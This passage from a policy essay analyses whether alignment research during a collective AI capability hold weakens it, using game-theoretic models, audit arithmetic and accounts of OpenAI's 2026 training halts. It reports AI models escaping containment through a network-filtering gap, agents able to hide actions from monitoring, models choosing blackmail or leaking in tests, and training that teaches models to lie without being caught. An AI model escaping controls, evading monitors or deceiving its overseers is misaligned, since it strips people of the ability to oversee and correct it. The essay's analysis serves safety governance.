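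### Whether safer technology leads rivals to take more risk

A company that breaks a hold also risks causing a disaster that would harm everyone, including itself. Better alignment should reduce that risk, which could remove one of the main reasons for restraint. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analysed this effect, called risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy a powerful technology.

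Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version raises both its chance of winning and the risk of disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the "enmity" between the two states and lies between 0 and 1. In a disaster, both get −1.

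In one example from Stafford and colleagues, e is 0.3, so losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. They varied the risk of the most powerful version and looked at the safest stable pattern of behaviour in each case. The last column of the table below follows from their settings.

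| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately | 17% |
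| 6% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately | 6% |

Reducing the technology's risk from 22% to 16% quadruples the overall risk, because states that had been waiting now deploy it. Once both states deploy the most powerful version, any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk. But even at 6%, the overall risk is higher than when the technology was so dangerous that both states held back.

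Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to backfire when rivals are less hostile to each other. Bitter rivals deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer makes a disaster less likely. Less hostile rivals may be holding back only because they fear a disaster, so making the technology safer could lead them to deploy it. This result is relevant to a capability hold because rivals in a hold are, by definition, holding back.

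How relevant depends on the model's assumptions:

- There are only two rivals, and each knows how advanced the other is.
- The first to succeed wins everything and the race ends.
- A shared disaster is worse for each side than losing.
- Safety improvements reach both sides equally.
- No agreement, inspector or penalty stops either side from deploying.

The last assumption matters most here. If developers comply because inspectors would catch them, making AI safer won't necessarily change their decision. The model applies better to a hold that rests mainly on fear of a catastrophe. It also treats winning as final, whereas a company that releases the best AI system may be overtaken within months.

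The states in the model also know the true risks. If they believed that a safety technique had reduced the risk from 22% to 16% when it had done nothing, they would deploy immediately, and by the same arithmetic the overall risk would rise from 4% to about 24%. An alignment technique that only looks effective could therefore do more damage than one that raises capability.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Techniques that developers have accumulated but not used might have this effect, because competitors can't see how far ahead a company would be if it applied them all.

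### Developers outside the agreement

Alignment methods can spread to developers that never joined the hold. This weakens the hold if those developers can use the methods to catch up, because members may then leave to avoid falling behind. A published training method is most useful to outsiders that already have a strong pretrained model and plenty of computing power.

People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment simplifies the decisions of a company with a board, lawyers and regulators, but the pressure to take risks when behind is familiar.

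Helping an outsider catch up doesn't always make a race more dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile state that is only slightly behind is willing to cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. But a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so the spread of methods could turn it into a competitor. In either case, the methods would make the outsider's models better behaved if it chose to use them for that.

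Sharing capability gains could persuade outsiders to join a hold. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep to the agreement without anyone forcing them. A country that accepted a capability limit might, for example, receive alignment techniques that made its permitted models more useful. The capability gain would then help hold the agreement together. For this to work, the leader must be able to withhold discoveries from a country that cheats, which is impossible once it has published them. This is one reason secrecy comes up in proposals for managing a hold.

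### Better behaviour and false confidence

Alignment research could also end a hold too soon by making models look safer than they are. Even if nobody cheats, politicians, customers and the developers themselves could see that models have become more honest and helpful and conclude that the alignment problem is solved.

How much a good test result should reassure people depends on whether an unsafe model would also have passed. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that new training has made a model trustworthy, and a 50% chance that it has only taught the model to behave well when tested. A trustworthy model would pass their audit 95% of the time and the other kind would pass 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is trustworthy rises to

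0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

So the pass is very weak evidence that the model is safe, even though its behaviour may have improved greatly. If unsafe models passed only 5% of the time, the pass would raise the chance that the model is safe to 95%.

This is probably the most serious way a gain could weaken a hold, because it makes a failed hold look successful. Developers meet the stated conditions and raise the limit, but the conditions didn't measure what mattered. Training that improved only visible behaviour could have the same effect without any capability gain, but a gain makes the problem worse by giving people a commercial reason to accept the favourable results.

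### Faster research and a legitimate end

Some capability gains can help a hold succeed. If alignment training makes a model more reliable at writing code and checking results, the model also becomes better at alignment research. This supports the hold if the extra research goes into alignment. The same improvement would help a company secretly working on capability, so the net effect depends on how well the hold prevents that work.

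Real progress on safety also gives developers a legitimate reason to raise the limit. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AI developers to make sure that serious alignment, safety or societal problems are sufficiently solved before going further. Raising the limit after such a period would not mean that it had failed, even if the research that justified the change also made models more capable. Developers may also accept a limit more readily if they know what would allow it to rise.

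Premise 5 is too strong as a general claim. Capability gains weaken a hold if it limits measured performance and leaves developers little room below the limit, or if it relies on fear of a disaster. They can support a hold that has effective inspections and leaves room for better products. In either case, the most important factor is whether the people running the hold can tell real progress in alignment from better behaviour in tests.

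### OpenAI's two halts in 2026

No group of AI companies has yet carried out a capability hold, so the closest real cases are two halts in training at OpenAI. OpenAI stopped both times because models had escaped their restrictions, and it did alignment work during each halt before restarting.

After the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and had not started by August 26.

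OpenAI paused training partly because it decided on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. The halt resembled a capability hold in this respect, though OpenAI set the threshold and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

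OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and gave alignment work priority when it moved tasks to more secure computing environments. This is roughly how one would expect companies to redirect their effort during a hold.

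In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes several changes to its alignment training:

- It made more use of graders that judge how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- It began building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.
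- It was developing long tasks in which a model has to stay within its permissions even after finding exposed passwords or meeting persuasive agents.

OpenAI had also said that it was improving its reward models and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. By August 26 it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models. This fits the accumulation argument, since alignment research done during a halt went straight into stronger systems. OpenAI didn't report in either post how much the changes affected capability. Better reward models could have raised it, while teaching models to stop when a task looks impossible could have lowered scores on some hard tests.

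OpenAI said the stricter security had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power again as the monitored models. It did not quantify the delays or claim to have lost customers, but it warned that many outside models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the delay probably mattered more.

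The second halt began in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand for another two and a half hours.

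The halt OpenAI announced on September 25 covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, so it was broader than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1, eleven days after the escape, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company planned to abandon the run that had produced the escaped model and start a new one with additional alignment improvements. It did not describe a specific competitive disadvantage from this halt.

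During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the Brotli flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. So the models' hacking ability helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, but the exercise also produced knowledge that attackers could use.

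The September escape came about a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards, which suggests that a developer can easily be too confident about when to resume. Outside scrutiny was incomplete. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

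The halts show that a leading company can stop some of its most important training, move people to safety work and then resume. They are weak evidence about a long collective hold because they lasted days or weeks, which is too short for a large stock of unused techniques to build up, for outsiders to catch up, or for investors to lose patience. OpenAI could also say that it would soon resume work. A company facing a limit with no fixed end date would have much stronger reasons to look for ways around it.

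A company that pauses alone also has different incentives from companies in a collective hold. OpenAI's competitors could keep training, so OpenAI risked losing ground with each day of delay, but no competitor was relying on it to keep a promise. In a collective hold, companies would lose less ground to one another but would have more to gain by cheating while the others complied. They would also find it harder to agree on the conditions for restarting. OpenAI needed to repair its containment and test the repairs, which engineers can do in weeks, while a hold meant for alignment research might have to wait for scientific discoveries.

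OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Government support for a longer hold looked unlikely at the time. President Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

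## Rules for alignment research during a hold

Capability gains weaken a hold only under certain conditions, so well-chosen rules might let alignment research continue without weakening the hold. The rules could restrict the research or the systems it produces, control who receives the results, or raise the hold's capability limit when a particular gain is worth having.

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would differ in practice. A hold limits scores on a programming test to 65%. A developer's best model scores 62%, and 10% of its reports on its own work contain a false claim. Researchers build a grader that detects deceptive answers by checking each claim against the code. After training with this grader, the model makes false claims in 2% of its reports, but its programming score rises to 67%, which breaches the hold.

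### Banning or licensing the research

A hold could ban any research that raises capability, whatever its purpose. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a treaty that comes close to this. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and post-training runs of more than 10^23. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could still use existing AI applications that are safe.

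The limits on computing power allow plenty of alignment research. Applying RLHF to the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a twentieth of what the treaty would allow for post-training. Even pretraining GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, would have been legal. These limits alone would not have stopped OpenAI from developing RLHF and using it to make GPT-3 much more useful.

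The ban on research depends on what the research leads to, so a good motive would not exempt anyone. Under it, testing an existing model for deception would normally be legal, but developing a more effective post-training method could be illegal, even if the inventor only wanted a more honest model.

The new grader would be hard to classify because it would both detect lies and improve the training of AI models to program. Its inventors and inspectors might not know which effect was larger until they had tried it. OpenAI's training in beneficial traits, for example, aimed at good behaviour but came with a large gain in software engineering. An agency enforcing the ban would have to refuse experiments with unpredictable results or license them one at a time.

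Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a moratorium in 2023, predicted that governments would start assessing safety projects for capability externalities before approving them. She expected this to slow safety research substantially, as drug regulation slows medicine. An agency could reduce the delay by exempting experiments on small models. Each training run by Anthropic's alignment agents used tens of thousands of times less computing than the treaty's limit on post-training. But an exemption would let researchers develop the grader on a small model and have it ready for a large one.

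Some people would ban more than the treaty does, at least at first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research.

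### Making human researchers smarter

If nearly all work on AI stopped, progress on alignment would have to come from somewhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment before anyone builds a more capable system. This avoids almost all capability externalities, since it doesn't require improving an AI model.

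Enhancing human intelligence to produce better researchers would probably take a very long time. A person born after embryo selection or gene editing would need about 20 years to become a researcher, and methods that work on adults are more speculative. The hold would have to last that long while computing became cheaper. Belrose calculated that if the price-performance of chips kept doubling every two and a half years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A secret project that needed a large data centre at the start might need only a few racks of chips by the end.

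Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in his essay on restraining AI development. He puts more weight on automated alignment research because human researchers are too scarce and slow. He also disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to abandon technical work and only campaign for restraint. Even if alignment is difficult, he thinks it's worth a serious effort to learn how to make AI systems safe, especially those that would do alignment research.

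### Whether alignment can advance while capability stands still

Belrose argued that alignment and capability are almost inseparable, and that alignment research may not flourish while capability research is on hold. Researchers need to try a method on a real system, see how it fails and correct it. A moratorium in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

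Belrose's evidence came from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. In her view this achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. Useful methods such as RLHF, Constitutional AI and model-written critiques came after researchers had capable language models. She thought the objection that these methods also raised capability supported her claim that alignment and capability research are hard to separate.

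The history supports a narrower conclusion than hers, that alignment research does badly when there are no capable models to study. But a hold in 2026 would leave researchers with very capable models, which Amodei considers much better to study than those of 2023. The field was also tiny before 2020, so its slow progress may partly reflect how few people worked in it.

Later experiments also count against the strong version of her argument. Anthropic's agents substantially reduced several alignment failures without using stronger models as subjects. Models of similar capability from different companies also differ greatly in how often they choose blackmail or leaking in tests. Developers can evidently improve behaviour a lot without waiting for capability to rise.

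Belrose's point about feedback still matters for a long hold. Nobody in 2023 could have studied a swarm like the one in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, because no such swarm existed. Researchers limited to models at a fixed level of capability may fix the failures they can see and learn little about those that appear only in stronger systems. Nobody knows how long that would take, but it would happen eventually if the hold never allowed stronger models.

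### Capping the finished system

A hold could let researchers try any technique, provided that no system they built exceeded the capability limit after all its training, including post-training. This rule avoids the need to predict the results of experiments, but it requires a good measure of capability.

Pretraining loss is not enough to measure capability, mainly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index still rose an estimated 52% as fast over time as those of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.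 Companies might also put more effort into post-training once it was the main way left to improve.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on pre-training perplexity is good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI. They point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. That model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was.

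凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan suggests tracking pretraining loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure reflects his main worry, that AI could start improving itself without human oversight. The new grader would raise the model's overall capability, and might speed up AI research by making the model better at programming. But if the training also made the model more honest, the model would probably be easier to monitor.

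If each measure had its own limit, the model would breach the hold because of its programming score, however honest it had become. With a limit on one combined score, better behaviour could offset better programming, but a company could also offset a dangerous skill by improving an unrelated safety score.

### Amodei's rules for new models

Kaplan's measures show what to watch, and Amodei's second essay proposes what should happen when a model becomes more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles that Amodei wants in law for companies at or near the frontier:

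- A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both their release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
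- Above set capability thresholds, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Requiring matching improvements makes these rules more flexible than a fixed cap. The developer in the example could argue that cutting false claims from 10% to 2% justifies a programming score two points above the threshold. A regulator would need to decide how much safety is enough for a given rise in capability. The developer would have an incentive to choose the safety test on which its model had improved most, so someone else should choose the test.

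A fixed cap would be easier to enforce, but it could make the model less honest. Suppose the grader's effects on honesty and programming grow evenly during training. The developer would have to stop 60% of the way through, when the model scores 65% and still makes false claims in about 5% of its reports. The developer could instead apply the full training to a weaker model that starts at 58% and ends at 63%. Customers and researchers would then have a less skilled but more trustworthy model.

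The developer could also leave the model unchanged and use the grader only to warn people about false claims. The model would still score 62%, and people would catch many of its lies. If the developer later let the model make ten attempts and used the grader to pick the best, the system could exceed the cap without any change to the model. The cap therefore has to apply to the model combined with any graders or other tools that help it.

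Few companies are bound by anything like this. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering binding rules.

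The accord's reported terms contain no cap on capability and no rule about capability gains from alignment research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord does offer some help with enforcement. Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and those evaluators could check whether a company had kept to a cap if a later agreement set one.

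### Restricting publication

A hold could let researchers develop alignment techniques that also raise capability substantially, but limit who learns about them. Secrecy would be most useful against outsiders who have plenty of computing power but lack the method. MIRI adopted a similar policy in 2018, keeping most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It did so partly because it worried that its research might help people build more capable AI.

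Under such a rule, the developer could tell other companies that it had reduced false claims to 2% without explaining how. It could also let them submit a limited number of answers for the grader to check. The limit matters because an outsider could otherwise collect enough of the grader's scores to train its own model. Secrecy might also keep the grader effective for longer, because later models could learn how to evade it if its design appeared in their training data.

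The main drawback of withholding a technique is that other developers' models stay less honest than they could be. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which competitors adopt safety methods the company has published. Carlsmith notes that a developer that drops out of the AI race can also help everyone by continuing to publish safety research. A publication rule that covered every alignment technique that raises capability would keep some of the most useful ones unpublished.

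Secrecy also makes a hold harder to check. A competitor that hears about a secret grader can't tell whether its owner has used it to train a model above the limit. Pachocki faced a small version of this problem when he published OpenAI's loss figures, which gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

How much checking a hold needs depends partly on how tempted its members are to break it. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if one rushes and succeeds first, 60% if its less careful rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to wait, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh anything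 it could gain.

In this example, each country can be content to wait as long as it believes the other is waiting. Secret research weakens that belief even when neither country has cheated. Carlsmith doesn't claim that real countries face these incentives. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is negligible might rush regardless of what its rival does.

Embedded evaluators would allow some checking while preserving some secrecy. They could inspect the grader, test every model trained with it and report whether any had passed the limit, without publishing the method. Other companies would have to trust the evaluators, as outsiders must with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Under a treaty between rival countries, each side would probably insist on its own inspectors.

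### Restricting use inside and outside the company

A limit on deployment could let the developer train the 67% model but not sell it. Customers would not get the extra programming ability, and criminals could not misuse it through the public product. According to Parekh, Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

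Internal use is the more important of the two for a hold. A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build the next one, and outsiders may not know how fast the company is progressing. Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow this down. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

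The two versions also differ in wording, which matters for alignment research. Häggström (2026) quotes both in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. During its 14 days, Anthropic will not use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", though Parekh says the company can still use it for safety and security work. The proposed law would bar the model from being "used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

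Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, while the proposed law could also cover its side effects. If researchers used a new model to design the deception grader, Anthropic's rule would permit the work because they wanted a more honest model. The proposed law might forbid it because the grader would also make the next model a better programmer. Judging research by its purpose protects alignment work, but it gives people a reason to describe ordinary capability research as alignment. A rule that also considers effects is harder to evade, but it could delay the research that the waiting period is meant to allow.

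Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. He calculates that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, the waits would add at most 84 days in total. By the same arithmetic, the longer wait that Amodei wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months. Both figures assume that a company makes no progress while it waits, although it could keep working with its previous model. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

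### Accepting gains that make research safer

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should deliberately seek some capability gains, which the rules so far treat as a drawback of alignment research. He expects AI to do most of the safety research during a hold, so he thinks progress will depend mainly on how capable an AI people can trust and whether they can understand its findings. In his view, developers should use the most capable systems that are not misaligned, watch them closely, and use each safety advance to trust slightly stronger ones. They should also protect these advances from theft, since a thief who got far enough ahead could force the hold to end.

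Kwa illustrates the choice with three hypothetical systems. The first two columns of numbers in the table are his. The other columns are based on an invented task that would take 40 years at normal speed and an invented 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe from outside the project, for example because someone breaks the hold. The totals are simple sums of the yearly risks.

| System | Speed of research | Yearly risk from the AI | Years needed | Risk from the AI | Total risk |
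|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 10 times normal | 0.2% | 4 | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Agent-3 | 20 times normal | 1.0% | 2 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Agent-4 | 40 times normal | 5.0% | 1 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Agent-2 at double speed | 20 times normal | 0.2% | 2 | 0.4% | 4.4% |

If the AI itself were the only danger, Agent-2 would be the best choice despite being the slowest. With the outside risk included, Agent-3 is safer because the work takes half as long. The last row shows the kind of advance Kwa wants, such as training data designed for alignment work that might double a system's speed and leave its alignment intact. He also mentions new model designs that bring most of the benefit of reasoning in internal numbers instead of words but still let people monitor the reasoning.

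The deception grader could be an advance of this kind. The more honest model would write better code for alignment experiments, and researchers would waste less time on false results. A hold could exempt the grader, allowing the developer to run the 67% model for safety research in a secure facility but not to sell it or use it to train a stronger one.

The exemption would be dangerous if the grader had only taught the model to deceive more skilfully. In training, the model earns a high reward when the grader finds no lie, whether the model told the truth or lied without being caught. If the developer also used the grader to measure the result, any lies it missed would count towards the fall from 10% to 2%. Evaluators would need a test that played no part in the training, such as a set of tasks where they already know what the model did. Even an honest model could do more damage if something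 else went wrong, because it programs better than before.

Kwa thinks the quality of management could change the rate of safety progress more than tenfold. He would rather have a one-year hold run by Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, than a three-year hold run by the average head of an AI company. This reliance on good management is a weakness of his proposal as a rule for many companies, because a treaty can set a numerical limit but can't ensure that each company judges well which capability gains are safe.

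One person who replied to Kwa guessed that AI would become dangerous before it could speed up research much. In that case the hold would have to start earlier, and no system would be both safe enough and fast enough for the role described in the table. Kwa answered that models seem to be improving faster at programming and mathematics than they are becoming misaligned or better at covert sabotage, though he admitted that tests of alignment are poor. The escapes and attacks in 2026 make the critic's worry more plausible, although the same models were already speeding up research.

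### Raising the limit in steps

Exempting one model doesn't settle when everyone else may go further. Another person who replied to Kwa expected everyone to die soon after a fixed-length hold ended, because alignment would still be unsolved. On that view, a three-year hold is worth three times as much as a one-year hold, only because people live longer. A hold that ends only when developers meet certain conditions avoids the fixed deadline, but it could last much longer.

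Carlsmith thinks that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the systems they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. He criticises proposals to shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely because they deal only with stopping, and can leave out the alignment research that the extra time is meant to allow. A hold also needs a way to give developers permission to continue. He thinks a country could reasonably make it illegal for a company to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. He would expect the company's safety case to be at least as detailed as those regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight.

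A hold built this way could treat the grader as a reason to consider the next step. Suppose the next limit is 70%, and the hold allows it only if evaluators can catch at least 95% of planted deceptions on tasks they know the answers to. If the grader meets that condition in an independent test, every member may train models up to 70%, which makes the 67% model legal. If it fails, the developer has to keep the model below 65% or use the grader only as a monitor. After a rise, researchers would study models at the new level before anyone proposed another. This would also give them the feedback that Belrose thought a moratorium would take away.

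Each step creates pressure to declare the condition met, especially from companies that already have a stronger model waiting. The condition could also prove to be the wrong one, if models at 70% deceived people in ways nobody had thought to plant. A sensible agreement would therefore let evaluators lower the limit. Lowering it would be unpopular once customers depended on the new models, so evaluators would probably need written authority to do so before the first rise.

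Carlsmith's greatest concern about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power, especially if it allows for safety research and for resuming development later. Somebody has to run the permitted research and decide who may continue. If one company or government had the only exemption for the 67% model, it would have the best AI programmer while the hold kept everyone else at 65%. A two-point lead would hardly matter, but repeated exemptions could give it a larger lead that the other members had agreed not to challenge. The members could reduce that danger by running the exempt models jointly or by sharing each advance once inspectors had approved it, though sharing would also let more people steal or misuse it.
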